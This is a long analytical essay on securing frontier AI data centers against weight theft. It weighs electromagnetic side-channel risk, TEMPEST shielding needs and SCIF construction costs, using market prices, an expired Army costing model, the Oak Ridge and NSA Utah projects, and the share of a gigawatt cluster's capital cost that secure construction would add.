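A model's structure contains much less information than its weights. Xiao and colleagues identified layers with 97.6 percent accuracy and their settings with 94 percent accuracy, which would help a rival understand a design or plan other attacks but would not provide a working copy of the model. Horvath and colleagues did extract weights, but from a tiny network, with a probe right beside an exposed chip. They also assumed that the attacker knew the network's inputs, which an eavesdropper outside a training hall usually wouldn't.

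None of these experiments obtained the complete weights of a large language model, and none took place in a hall full of data center hardware. But university researchers ran them with fairly modest equipment, and a state agency could spend far more.

### The dispute over need

In the Gladstone AI report *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) treat emanations as a serious gap in the security of AI sites. They acknowledge the argument that side channels carry too little data to steal weights and could at most reveal keys or other useful details. But their investigation led them to think foreign capabilities may be well ahead of what is publicly known, and that some states could plausibly extract weights directly "under certain conditions". The passage that appears to explain why is redacted.

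They do describe one piece of supporting evidence, a live demonstration they saw of an attack that reconstructed a small AI model's architecture from the power consumption of the hardware running it. This is consistent with the published experiments but adds little evidence that a frontier model could be stolen this way. Readers without access to the redacted material have to decide how far to trust the authors' sources.

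They recommend involving intelligence agencies from the design stage and building on remote sites, away from dense cities. They also recommend remote sites for research offices, since microphones and other sensors are easy to hide in a busy street. Some of the defenses they recommend, such as keeping air ducts away from sensitive equipment, must be planned before construction starts.

One argument against the need for shielding is the number of chips. If 10,000 chips at about the same distance emit equally strong but unrelated signals, each accounts for a ten-thousandth of the total power, which is 40 dB below the total. Horvath and colleagues agree that parallel computing generally adds noise, and that the billions or trillions of weights in a modern model make extraction hard.

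Parallelism isn't a dependable defense, though. Chips in a training cluster often perform similar operations in step, so their signals are partly related, and the combined signal might reveal timing or structure. Horvath and colleagues also improved their attack by treating groups of parallel operations together. They point out that if a company adapts a public model by changing a small subset of its weights, an attacker only has to recover the changes. This matters less for a lab that trains its own model from scratch.

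The sheer size of a frontier model seems to me a stronger defense than noise.

The two-terabyte model from the earlier examples contains 16 trillion bits. At 1,000 bits per second, leaking the whole model would take about 500 years, and even at a million bits per second it would take about six months. The weights also keep changing during training, so a slow leak would produce a mixture of different versions. A 256-bit key would leak in about a quarter of a second at 1,000 bits per second. These rates are illustrative, but the model is so large that the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures.

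Encrypted links protect data on the cables between chips, but Thiergart and colleagues note that the data has to be unencrypted while a chip computes with it. Encryption also makes the keys a more attractive target.

These arguments support strong shielding around key-handling machines and careful filtering of power lines. Distance provides much of the protection for the rest of a remote hall. A hall beside a public road, or one that shares a wall with uncontrolled space, would need more protection. Credible evidence that states can recover weights in bulk from a distance would change this assessment.

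### Deciding for a particular hall

The draft SL5 standard requires radio shielding for all Red Zones but doesn't specify how much the walls must provide. It refers builders to TEMPEST/1-92, which its reference list describes as a set of laboratory test requirements. Such a document can help determine what equipment emits, but it doesn't explain how to build a shielded hall. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open which TEMPEST zone a Red Zone belongs to, and whether shielded racks must meet NSA 94-106 in full or only a reduced version. For example, if the hall's walls provide 40 dB, racks rated at 60 dB would bring the total to roughly 100 dB.

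Government projects settle such questions through a certified specialist's TEMPEST countermeasure review. According to Lynch and Heup, the Navy wants the results in time to include them in a project's scope and budget. Their briefing also lists a January 2023 Navy directive that makes radio countermeasures mandatory for all new Navy SCIFs, rather than leaving the decision to be made case by case. The certified specialists are government employees, so a private lab would need to arrange access to one or find people with similar experience.

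The most useful measurement would be the strength of any data-bearing signal at the nearest place an eavesdropper could reach. Testers would measure this while the hall ran realistic training and inference jobs, checking power lines, pipes and other conductors as well as the air. They would need to look for signals related to protected data, because a busy data center also emits plenty of radio noise that reveals nothing useful.

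Suppose such a signal at the fence was 25 dB above the level that specialists considered safe. Shielding that provided 40 dB of attenuation would bring it 15 dB below that level, and a 100 dB enclosure would be excessive. If the signal was already below the safe level, the hall might need only filters on its power lines. The government's limits are largely classified, which is another reason a lab would want official help.

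The owner needs to know whether the hall requires shielding before it is built. A reasonable approach is to measure the signals from a few working racks in a test chamber, then estimate how much the planned walls and the distance to the fence would weaken them. Once the shell is up, testers can check the estimate with a transmitter inside and a receiver at the fence, while adding metal to the walls is still fairly easy. The design should include some margin because later chips may emit stronger signals or use different frequencies.

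## What does classified space cost per square foot?

Published prices for SCIFs run from under $300 to $1,800 per square foot. Most come from firms that build secure rooms or advise on them, and are mainly for offices. The US Army Corps of Engineers once published a more detailed method for estimating how much security adds to the cost of an ordinary building. This method gives higher figures, especially for a shielded site, but is poorly suited to data halls.

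### Market prices

*Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025), an article in the trade magazine Area Development, gives an average cost of $350 to $1,000 per square foot for anything from a room the size of a shipping container to a whole building. The article doesn't specify whether this includes the building's shell, shielding or security supervision. It advises defense contractors to hire experienced consultants, and may have come from a company that sells such advice, since its title is nearly the same as that of a guide from the property services firm JLL, *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* (2025).

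Plante Moran, an advisory firm that helps clients find SCIF space, wrote in May 2026 that larger SCIFs cost around $500 per square foot and that small or complex ones often exceed $1,000. It attributed the expense partly to cleared labor, continuous security oversight, alarms and radio shielding, but gave no breakdown.

*The top factors and applications that increase the price*, a guide by the SCIF builder Adamo Security with prices updated in 2024, is more specific about size.

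| Source | Type of space | Price per square foot |
|---|---|---|
| Area Development, early 2025 | SCIFs of any size | $350 to $1,000 |
| Plante Moran, May 2026 | Larger SCIFs | About $500 |
| Plante Moran, May 2026 | Smaller or more complex SCIFs | Often over $1,000 |
| Adamo Security, 2024 | Under 200 square feet | At least $900, and as much as $1,800 |
| Adamo Security, 2024 | About 8,000 square feet | Potentially under $300 |
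| Adamo Security, 2024 | Renovation of existing space | $600 to $750 on average |

A builder has some incentive to advertise low starting prices. Plante Moran promotes renting as an alternative to building, and high construction costs make renting look better. These incentives don't explain the whole spread in prices, because the projects also differ widely. Adamo's price, for example, depends on whether the room can use the existing building's electrical, plumbing and air-conditioning systems and whether the customer needs backup power.

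Adamo warns that specifying the stricter sound rating for interior walls and doors that don't need it can add more than 15 percent to a project's cost. Compressed schedules also raise the price through overtime and rushed orders, which would affect an AI lab trying to build quickly.

These prices cover finished space, including the floors, lights and ducts that any office needs. If a large SCIF costs $500 per square foot in total, the security premium must be less than that.

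### Why small rooms cost more

Every SCIF, whatever its size, needs a design, a project manager, security oversight, an alarm system, an access control system and a sound-rated door with a high-security lock. Adamo describes these as fixed costs, which add less per square foot in a larger room.

Adamo's prices suggest that a SCIF has a fixed cost of roughly $123,000, if every additional square foot costs the same. A 200-square-foot room at $900 per square foot costs $180,000, and an 8,000-square-foot suite at $300 per square foot costs $2.4 million. The additional 7,800 square feet therefore cost $2.22 million, or about $285 each. At that rate, the small room's area accounts for about $57,000 of its price, and the remaining $123,000 is the fixed cost.

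On these assumptions, halving a 600-square-foot room would cut its price from about $294,000 to $208,000, a saving of only 29 percent. The price per square foot would rise from $490 to $695. These estimates come from a line drawn through two approximate prices, so the exact figures aren't very reliable, but they show why the cost per square foot of small rooms is a bad guide to that of large ones.

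It also shows that the savings from spreading fixed costs over more space run out fairly early. Fixed costs, such as a door and an alarm panel, account for only about 5 percent of the price of the 8,000-square-foot suite, so making it 100 times larger would save at most another $15 per square foot in fixed costs. A large campus might also get discounts on materials or become more efficient through repetition.

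### The Army's costing model

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) gave military planners a worksheet for early budgets. A planner starts with the cost per square foot of a general-purpose office building, adjusted for the SCIF's location, size and expected construction date. The planner then chooses factors for size, threat, TEMPEST, location and labor, adds them up, and multiplies the office cost by the total.

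One total covers additional construction, and the other covers "security administration", the work of supervising security during the project. The Corps expected agencies to pay for security administration through a separate contract. Both totals are added to the cost of the building, so together they correspond to the security premium.

These are the factors for a site in the continental United States:

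| Choice | Construction | Security administration |
|---|---|---|
| Size: up to 5,000 sq ft | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Size: 5,000 to 50,000 sq ft | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Size: 50,000 sq ft or more | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Threat: low or medium | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Threat: high, in a building with low vulnerability | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Threat: critical or high, or a highly vulnerable building | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| TEMPEST: no shielding needed | 0.30 | 0.10 |
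| TEMPEST: shielding needed | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Location | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Labor | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The Corps' example is a 7,500-square-foot SCIF in a 43,400-square-foot brigade headquarters, with a low or medium threat and no shielding. The construction factors are 0.40 for size, 0.30 for TEMPEST and 0.10 for labor, which total 0.80. The security factors are 0.30 for size, 0.50 for threat and 0.10 for TEMPEST, which total 0.90. The worksheet multiplies each total by the office cost of $252.40 per square foot. This adds $201.92 per square foot for construction and $227.16 for security administration, or about $429 on top of the office cost.

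The Corps rounds these figures and budgets $1.515 million for the construction and $1.7025 million for the supervision. The headquarters itself costs $6.99 million. Securing about 17 percent of its floor area therefore raises the cost by 46 percent, and more than half of the increase pays for supervision.

The bulletin expired in October 2014. A few months later, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Roles and Responsibilities for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF) Planning and Design* (2015) still directed planners to the costing model. It warned that costs could be "vastly understated" if planners defined the project badly. The 2015 bulletin expired in January 2017.

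Nothing in current Defense Department guidance appears to replace the expired model, so it is still the best public starting point. The Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) requires planners to budget for security and TEMPEST measures from the start, but leaves them to work out the amounts. The department's *DoD Facilities Pricing Guide* (2026) covers common military buildings and warns that its unit costs may not suit facilities with unique requirements. The closest later tool, described in the *ESS Budget Estimator User's Manual* (2022), takes the number and size of a building's SCIFs as inputs but prices only electronic security, such as alarms, cameras and access control.

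### A large site, with and without shielding

For a US site above 50,000 square feet that needs shielding and falls in the highest threat category, the construction factors are 0.30 for size, 1.00 for shielding and 0.10 for labor, which sum to 1.40. The security factors are 0.20, 0.90 and 0.20, which sum to 1.30. At the same $252.40 office cost, construction adds $353 per square foot and security administration adds $328, for a total of about $681 in 2012 dollars.

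Without shielding and in the lowest threat category, the totals fall to 0.70 and 0.80, which makes the additions $177 and $202, or about $379 together.

The highest category is a cautious choice for an American site. The Department's 2023 criteria generally require workers on a SCIF in the United States to be US citizens or other "U.S. persons". Abroad, the workers who do the finishing also need clearances that depend on the country's threat category. An ordinary government SCIF in the United States would probably fall at the lower end of the model's range. But an AI lab trying to meet SL5 expects an attack by one of the most capable states, so the higher estimate is relevant too.

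Both estimates are about a third too high for a very large site. The Corps adjusted the $252.40 for a 7,500-square-foot space, and large buildings usually cost less per square foot. The Department of Defense's *Programming Cost Estimates for Military Construction* (2026) gives size factors for office buildings relative to a 45,000-square-foot reference. The factor is 1.232 for a 7,500-square-foot building and 0.92 for one larger than about 137,000 square feet. Applying these modern factors to the 2012 price reduces it to about $188, which lowers the two estimates to roughly $509 and $283.

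### Conversion to current prices

Military cost engineers normally update old contract prices with the DoD Selling Price Index, an average of three national construction indexes. The Corps model is more direct because a planner can enter today's price for the office building.

The Department's 2026 estimating guide uses $503 per square foot for a multi-purpose administrative building, the closest match to the Corps' office. Multiplying by 0.92 for a very large site gives about $463. The guide dates the $503 to October 2021, and applying its escalation factor of 1.1062 gives about $512 per square foot in October 2026 prices.

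| Example | Total factor | Added cost on the bulletin's 2012 base | Added cost at October 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 sq ft, lowest threat, no shielding | 1.70 | $429 | $1,165 |
| Very large site, lowest threat, no shielding | 1.50 | $379 | $768 |
| Very large site, highest threat, shielding | 2.70 | $681 | $1,382 |

The last column corrects the office price for size, which raises the small SCIF's figure more than the others. For the large sites, the model's premium is now about $770 to $1,380 per square foot, many times the $100 used in the earlier example of where to draw the perimeter.

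The conversion may count some inflation twice in its escalation step. The Department warns that the numbers in its example may not correspond to one another or be current, and if the $503 already reflects later prices, the results should be about a tenth lower. The conversion also assumes that SCIF features have become more expensive at the same rate as military offices. For a 7,500-square-foot building, the office price has risen from $252.40 in the bulletin to $686, about 2.7 times the original price. Some of that increase probably reflects new requirements for military buildings, which wouldn't necessarily make drywall or alarms more expensive.

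The updated model seems too high for ordinary projects when compared with market prices. At 7,500 square feet without shielding, it adds $548 per square foot for construction alone, excluding supervision and the building itself. Adamo's price for a slightly larger SCIF could be under $300 per square foot in total. That price might leave out supervision by the customer and depend on using an existing building's equipment, but these differences seem too small to explain the whole gap. Government construction may cost more, or the old factors may have included a generous margin.

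### Shielding and supervision

Shielding is the largest construction factor in the model. Choosing it raises the TEMPEST factor from 0.30 to 1.00 and the associated security factor from 0.10 to 0.20. At current prices, together they add about $410 per square foot to the cost of a very large site. Moving from the lowest threat category to the highest adds about $205 per square foot, all of it for supervision.

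The worksheet has only one option for shielding, so a planner who needs foil in the walls enters the same factor as one who needs a full NSA 94-106 enclosure. The $410 is therefore a kind of average, and the Corps didn't explain which type of shielding it assumed.

The Navy's reconstruction of its weapons station at China Lake, California, includes nearly 330,000 square feet of space built to ICD 705. Dahms and Cartagena, who worked for the office in charge of the construction, write that security requirements raised costs "well above conventional construction". They report that few US manufacturers supply shielding materials and that the conductive tape for sealing foil seams costs more than $500 per 100-foot roll.

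The tape is expensive, but it can't account for much of the model's $410. The 1,000-foot-square hall from earlier has 2.12 million square feet of surface. If the foil came in strips four feet wide, the hall would have about 530,000 feet of seams and need 5,300 rolls of tape, which would cost roughly $2.7 million, or less than $3 per square foot of floor. This ignores waste and the seams at corners, but even several times as much tape would be a small part of the premium. Most of the expense must come from skilled labor, doors, filters, treated openings and testing. Dahms and Cartagena strongly recommend factory-made shielded doors because workers find it very hard to achieve the same quality on site.

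Supervision is a less obvious cost than the added walls, doors and shielding, but it accounts for about half of the premium. In the high-threat example, supervision costs $665 per square foot at current prices, compared with $717 for the added construction. In the low-threat example, it costs $410, compared with $358.

The builder's bill may also include some costs of supervision. The National Security Agency's budget request for fiscal year 2026 describes a building made entirely to SCIF standards and lists workers' clearances and "labor inefficiencies" from escorts among the building's special costs. The builder still has to pay an electrician who is waiting for an escort, for example. The Corps worksheet doesn't show whether its factors include this lost time.

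The model also sets the labor factor for security administration at zero for American sites, which implies that they have no trouble finding people to supervise them. Abroad, it is 0.40 where suitable staff live within commuting distance and 0.90 where the project has to pay them to travel. A remote AI campus might face similar travel costs. At $512 per square foot, a factor of 0.90 would add $461, though the shortage would have to be very severe to justify that.

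### How well the model fits a data hall

The Corps designed its model for offices and headquarters, and its largest size category starts at 50,000 square feet. An AI campus with 2 million square feet of data halls would be 40 times that size. At $410 per square foot, supervision would cost $820 million even in the low-threat case, which looks excessive.

A different method gives a much lower figure. The worksheet assigns an "observation level" to each threat category, from 9 percent in the lowest to 25 percent in the highest, but doesn't define the term. This method assumes it means the hours security staff spend observing as a percentage of the hours builders work. The Department's location factors treat labor as 35 percent of construction cost.

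In the low-threat case, the building and its security features cost about $870 per square foot ($512 plus $358), including about $305 for labor. Observation at 9 percent of labor would add $27 per square foot if observers cost as much as builders, or $55 if they cost twice as much. In the high-threat case, observation would add $107 to $215 by the same method. With the more expensive observers, the premium would then fall to about $410 per square foot without shielding and $930 with it.

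These lower figures omit guards, searches, secure storage for materials, and record-keeping, so they probably understate the cost. But covering those things at a large site shouldn't cost $355 per square foot, which would be $710 million over 2 million square feet. For a hall whose cooling and power lines need no unusual treatment, about $400 to $1,400 per square foot seems reasonable. The lower end also fits better with Plante Moran's total of $500 per square foot for larger SCIFs.

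Power and cooling could take the cost outside this range. Under the Department's 2023 criteria, rooms full of equipment need special cooling, but the example given is a telecommunications room with up to five times the heat density of a typical office. A 100-megawatt hall of 200,000 square feet would produce 500 watts of heat per square foot. A typical office produces only a few watts per square foot, so the hall's heat density could be 100 times as high.

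The Corps model has no factor for the openings needed to remove this heat. By the earlier calculation, a shielded 100-megawatt hall might need more than 3,000 narrow water pipes in each direction if the designer relied on pipe width alone to block radio waves. If a 200,000-square-foot hall had 6,000 openings, treating and testing them at $1,000 each would add $30 per square foot of floor, and at $10,000 each would add $300. A better design could avoid many of these pipes, but the alternatives and the power filters would also add costs.

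The office price is a better basis than the data center price for estimating the cost of the perimeter, with the openings priced separately. Suppose a data center hall with all its power and cooling equipment costs $5,000 per square foot. The high-threat factor of 2.70 would add $13,500 per square foot, nearly ten times the estimate based on an office. Most of that increase would be meaningless, since expensive cooling equipment doesn't increase the drywall or foil a wall needs.

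Some features of a data hall should make it cheaper than the model's estimate. It needs few doors and little soundproofing, and the Department advises designers to keep utilities and general support spaces outside the secure area. The Department also recommends combining SCIFs where possible to avoid paying for duplicate security systems and accreditation, and a large hall already avoids that duplication.

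A contractor could estimate the cost better by pricing the walls, floor and ceiling by surface area, the pipes and power lines by number and size, and the supervision by hours of work inside the secure perimeter. At China Lake, the trades practiced ICD 705 construction on a mock-up before starting on the real buildings. For an AI hall, they could practice on a section of shielded wall with full-size coolant pipes and power connections, which would also show what each opening costs to build and test.

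## What have large secure computing centers cost, and how long did they take?

These estimates came from office prices and an expired Army worksheet, but they can be checked against real projects. Few projects are useful comparisons, because the building has to be both secure and full of computers, and the agencies that own such buildings publish little about them. The best public examples are a facility that Oak Ridge National Laboratory plans to build in Tennessee and the National Security Agency's data center in Utah. Each has at most about a tenth of the power of a gigawatt AI campus.

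### The Government Computing Facility at Oak Ridge

The Oak Ridge project appears to be the closest public match to a secure AI data center. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's fact sheet *Government Computing Facility* describes a classified computing center with about 329,000 gross square feet of floor space and 70 to 100 megawatts of power and cooling. Two data halls take up the upper level of a two-story building, above the mechanical and electrical rooms. A three-story wing beside it will house operators, researchers and support staff. The laboratory intends to follow ICD 705 throughout design and construction.

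The fact sheet doesn't show where the SCIF perimeter will run. If the laboratory leaves the mechanical and electrical rooms outside it, as the Defense Department advises for its own SCIFs, the secure area could be much smaller than 329,000 square feet. Dividing the cost of security by the area of the whole building would then understate the cost per secure square foot.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimated the contract at $200 million in a procurement notice published ahead of a May 2026 briefing for contractors. It expected to invite bids in October 2026 and choose a builder in March 2027. The facility is missing from a later copy of the laboratory's *Business Opportunities*, a list of upcoming contracts, so the laboratory may have invited bids, postponed the contract or dropped it. The laboratory doesn't appear to have announced a completion date.

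### What the $200 million covers

The notice doesn't specify what the $200 million includes, but its industry code is for constructing commercial and institutional buildings. Most of the design work falls under a separate contract. *Architect-Engineering Design Support Opportunities* (Hill, Shillings and colleagues, 2025) lists that contract at $20 million, including some help during construction. These slides for potential bidders give the building's size as about 300,000 square feet, so the planned size grew by roughly 10 percent between December 2025 and the construction notice.

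The building contract almost certainly doesn't include the computers. The laboratory is also buying a supercomputer called Discovery, and BidBanana's *Financing Options for Supercomputer Hardware at Oak Ridge National Laboratory* (2026) gives its expected hardware value as $350 million to $450 million. That one machine would cost about twice as much as the building contract.

Even without computers, $200 million looks low. At $512 per square foot, the price used earlier for a very large military office building, an ordinary office of this size would cost about $168 million. That would leave $32 million for all the SCIF features and for 70 to 100 megawatts of power and cooling equipment. Even if the laboratory spent nothing on security, it would have less than $500,000 per megawatt for that equipment. The Corps model's added construction, at $358 per square foot without shielding, would alone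 cost $118 million.

The contract may therefore leave out expensive equipment, such as generators and chillers, which the laboratory could buy separately. It may also cover only part of the project, since Oak Ridge National Laboratory has advertised for a *Senior Project Controls Staff Member* to lead cost and schedule control for "phase 1" of the facility.

Another advertisement suggests a larger budget for the Government Computing Facility. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Project Manager, Laboratory Modernization Division* (2025) describes a $500 million high-security data center and lists knowledge of ICD 705 as a preferred qualification. It doesn't name the facility, but the two are probably the same project, because Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Electrical Engineer* (2026), from the same division, uses the same phrase for the Government Computing Facility, "large-scale, high-security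 data center".

The $500 million could include design, project management, later phases and a reserve for unexpected costs. It probably excludes the supercomputers too, because the advertised job is to manage the design and construction of the facility until its handover to operations. The figure is an early one, since the laboratory advertised the job in August 2025, four months before the conceptual design was due. In February 2026, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Project Controls Staff Member* (2026) still listed the duty of developing a cost and schedule baseline, which is the agreed budget and timetable against which managers measure progress.

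The larger budget is about $1,520 per square foot. Subtracting the office price of $512 leaves roughly $1,008 for security, power and cooling. If security cost $768, the Corps model's low-threat premium without shielding, only $240 per square foot would remain for power and cooling. That is $79 million for the whole facility, or about $0.8 million to $1.1 million per megawatt, which seems too little for the equipment. The alternative method's lower premium of $410 would leave $197 million, or $2.0 million to $2.8 million per megawatt.

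This is weak evidence that the security premium at Oak Ridge will be near the bottom of the $400 to $1,400 range. The laboratory could also have left equipment out of the $500 million or budgeted too little. A breakdown of the winning bid would be much more informative than either published total.

### The Utah Data Center

The NSA's Utah Data Center is a finished site on a National Guard base south of Salt Lake City. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers managed its construction. News reports from 2013 agree on its purpose but differ on its cost and size.

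WYSU's *Amid Data Controversy, NSA Builds Its Biggest Data Farm* (2013) puts the cost of the NSA's Utah Data Center at $1.2 billion and describes 1.5 million square feet of "top secret space". KSL's *NSA's Utah Data Center nearing final inspection* gives $1.5 billion and 1 million square feet. The Register (2013) reported $1.4 billion, excluding the Cray supercomputers to be installed there, for a site of more than 1 million square feet. Baxtel's directory entry *NSA Utah Data Center*, a weaker source, gives $1.7 billion.

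The differences might come from counting different buildings, phases or equipment. Pentagon budget papers would be a better source than these reports for both Utah and the NSA's computing buildings at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland.

Sources disagree less about the computing space and power. WYSU gives 100,000 square feet for the computers, and Baxtel lists four halls of 25,000 square feet each, which is the same area. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the site would constantly use 65 megawatts. The computers occupy about 7 to 10 percent of the floor, depending on which total floor area is right. Each hall is much smaller than an AI company might want, so Utah offers little evidence about securing a single room of several hundred thousand square feet.

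The Utah site was under construction in 2012, the year of the Corps model's prices, so it allows a rough test of the model. For a very large building, the model's premium was $283 to $509 per square foot, depending on threat and shielding. For 1 million square feet, that adds $283 million to $509 million, or 19 to 34 percent of a $1.5 billion project. For 1.5 million square feet, it adds $425 million to $764 million, or 35 to 64 percent of a $1.2 billion project.

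The highest security estimate, $764 million, is hard to believe. Ordinary office construction would have added about $282 million at the model's size-corrected price of $188 per square foot, leaving the NSA only $154 million for 65 megawatts of power and cooling, or $2.4 million per megawatt. That seems too little for a site with its own backup generators. Either the secure area was smaller than 1.5 million square feet, the site didn't need the most expensive protection, or the model overestimates costs at this scale.

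The lowest figure does fit within the project's total. Spending $283 million on security and $188 million on the office construction would leave more than $1 billion of a $1.5 billion project for power, cooling and everything else. Utah's published totals are compatible with a modest security premium, but they can't establish what the NSA paid for security.

### The electrical failures

The best-documented problem at Utah was its power supply. Ten electrical failures damaged the site over 13 months, beginning in August 2012. Route Fifty's *Meltdowns zap NSA's giant new data center* (2013), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, attributes them to arc faults, in which current jumps through the air between conductors. The resulting explosions melted metal and destroyed hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of equipment.

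Even $1 million in equipment losses would have been less than 0.1 percent of the $1.2 billion project budget. The delay was more serious, since Route Fifty reported that operations would start a year later than planned.

Data Center Knowledge, also citing the Journal, wrote that the investigation had involved more than 30 independent experts, who carried out 160 tests over 50,000 hours. Shared equally among 30 people, that would be nearly ten months of full-time work each. The backup generators had also failed numerous tests, officials disagreed about whether they understood the cause, and nobody had yet tested the cooling systems.

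The NSA and the Corps were more optimistic, and both described the electrical problems as resolved or nearly so. An NSA spokeswoman said the agency had mitigated the failures that occurred during testing, according to KPBS's *NSA says it has mitigated meltdowns at Utah data* (2013).

None of these accounts lists the SCIF requirements as a cause. An ordinary data center could have had the same faults, and an AI campus with more than ten times the Utah center's power would have far more electrical equipment to test. Such faults could still take longer to fix at a secure site if the experts needed clearances or escorts.

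### Classified projects without a usable price

The Energy Department is planning another classified data center at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina, because the site's existing data centers lack the electricity, cooling or space for expected growth. The department's environmental review notice, *CX-034617* (2025), describes an interim project of one or more standalone buildings for server racks. It gives no cost, floor area, power capacity or construction dates.

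This project is easy to confuse with a much larger one at the same site. W.Media's *US government picks Savannah River Site for 1 GW AI data center* (2026) reports plans for a gigawatt AI data center with its own power generation, as part of a public-private partnership. Being at a nuclear weapons site doesn't make that data center a SCIF, so its price may not include the cost of building to ICD 705.

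In June 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration announced a cloud service with Amazon Web Services for secret information, including restricted data about nuclear weapons (NNSA, 2026). This is evidence that a commercial provider can work within a classified system. It doesn't show what a secure building costs, because a cloud service can use existing buildings and equipment.

### The figures side by side

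The table lists the competing estimates for Oak Ridge and Utah separately. The Oak Ridge costs are forecasts, and the Utah costs are not adjusted for inflation. The unit costs are calculated from the published totals.

| Project and source of cost | Area, sq ft | Power, MW | Cost | Cost per sq ft | Cost per MW | Start | Finish | Computers included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, 2026 construction notice | 329,000 | 70 to 100 | $200 million | $608 | $2.0 to $2.9 million | Builder due March 2027 | Not announced | Almost certainly not |
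| Oak Ridge, 2025 job advertisement (probable match) | 329,000 | 70 to 100 | $500 million | $1,520 | $5.0 to $7.1 million | Builder due March 2027 | Not announced | Probably not |
| Utah, WYSU | 1.5 million | 65 | $1.2 billion | $800 | $18.5 million | About 2010 | 2014 | Unclear |
| Utah, The Register | Over 1 million | 65 | $1.4 billion | Under $1,400 | $21.5 million | About 2010 | 2014 | No |
| Utah, KSL | 1 million | 65 | $1.5 billion | $1,500 | $23.1 million | About 2010 | 2014 | Unclear |

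Utah and Oak Ridge have similar costs per square foot, but Utah's cost per megawatt is several times as high, mainly because Oak Ridge plans to fit much more power into each square foot. Its 70 to 100 megawatts come to about 210 to 300 watts per square foot of the whole building, compared with 43 to 65 at Utah. Adjusting for inflation would widen the gap in cost per megawatt, because the Utah prices are more than a decade older.

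An AI data hall is likely to be dense too, so power is the better basis for comparing whole projects, though not for estimating the cost of the secure perimeter. At Utah's cost per megawatt, a gigawatt campus would cost $18.5 billion to $23.1 billion. At the rate implied by the larger Oak Ridge budget, it would cost $5.0 billion to $7.1 billion. Both ranges include ordinary construction, power and cooling, and none of the published totals lists the cost of security separately.

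A project's cost can also be split between budgets, so one budget may leave out much of it. According to WVTF's *Jefferson Lab breaks ground on powerful new computing center* (2026), Virginia committed $49 million to design and fund a building for an unclassified data facility at Jefferson Lab, a physics laboratory in the state, while the federal computing project that will use the building may cost up to $500 million. A similar split could explain part of the difference between the two Oak Ridge figures.

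### How long the projects took

By October 2013, the NSA's Utah site had been under construction for nearly four years, according to Data Center Knowledge. That implies a start around early 2010, though the four years may include preparatory work. The NSA had planned to open the site that fall. Baxtel gives 2014 as the completion year, which would make the total roughly four to five years.

Oak Ridge will have spent about 19 months on planning before it chooses a builder, which it plans to do in March 2027, if its August 2025 advertisement for a project manager was for the Government Computing Facility. The laboratory expected to hire the designers in April 2026, 11 months before choosing the builder. Even if construction took just two years, which is an optimistic assumption rather than a published schedule, the facility would not be finished until March 2029.

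Security probably doesn't account for all of this time, since Jefferson Lab's unclassified project has a longer timetable. The Energy Department chose the laboratory to lead it in 2023, officials broke ground on the building in June 2026, and operations should begin in 2030. Public funding and procurement can take years even for a project without a SCIF. A private AI company could avoid some of those steps, so the full length of these projects isn't a good estimate of the time ICD 705 adds.

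## What share of a frontier cluster's capital cost would secure construction be?

Secure construction would probably add between 2 and 17 percent to the capital cost of a gigawatt AI cluster, if the earlier estimate of $400 to $1,400 per square foot is right. The range comes from multiplying the floor area inside the secure perimeter by the added cost per square foot, then dividing by the cost of the whole cluster.

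### What a gigawatt cluster costs

The research organization Epoch AI estimates the size and cost of large AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* gives a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the power available to the servers and network equipment. Of this, $26 billion pays for the servers and network, and the other $12 billion pays for the building, its electrical and cooling equipment, construction labor, land, and utility works such as substations.

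Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave higher figures of $30 billion for hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Hardware is still about two-thirds of the total, but the drop from $44 billion to $38 billion makes a security premium of any given dollar amount about 16 percent larger as a share of the cost.

A "gigawatt campus" in a news report may have less than a gigawatt of IT power, because the figure may be total facility power, which also covers cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch assumes by default that facility power peaks at 1.2 times IT power for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for others. A gigawatt of facility power costs only about $30 billion because it supports fewer servers. IT power is the better basis for comparison here because the $38 billion figure refers to it.

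Epoch applies the same cost per watt to every site, although it acknowledges that real costs vary with the chips, the negotiated price, local labor and tax breaks. Its figure also seems to leave out on-site power plants. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), at least three of the seven US sites in Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, will have their own gas plants.

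SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary that builds data centers for tenants who supply their own servers, expects to spend much more on construction. Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), an automated summary of the company's stock market filing, gives $173 billion of data center spending for 8.8 gigawatts of IT power. That is nearly $20 billion per gigawatt without servers, compared with Epoch's $12 billion. The spending is spread over about six years, so the total may include expected price increases. If SB Energy's cost per gigawatt were typical, a whole cluster would cost about $46 billion per gigawatt, and security would be a smaller share of it.

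### How much floor a gigawatt needs

Oak Ridge National Laboratory plans 329,000 square feet for 70 to 100 megawatts of power and cooling. At that ratio, a gigawatt would need 3.3 million to 4.7 million square feet. An AI company could probably secure less than that by leaving the mechanical and electrical rooms outside the secure perimeter. But the 70 to 100 megawatts may have to power the cooling as well as the computers, in which case the area per gigawatt of IT power would be perhaps 30 percent higher.

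A dense commercial campus needs much less floor space. SB Energy is building one for OpenAI in Milam County, Texas, as part of Stargate. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) describes the first phase as a single-story building of 548,950 square feet, with four data halls, supporting infrastructure, a loading dock and offices.

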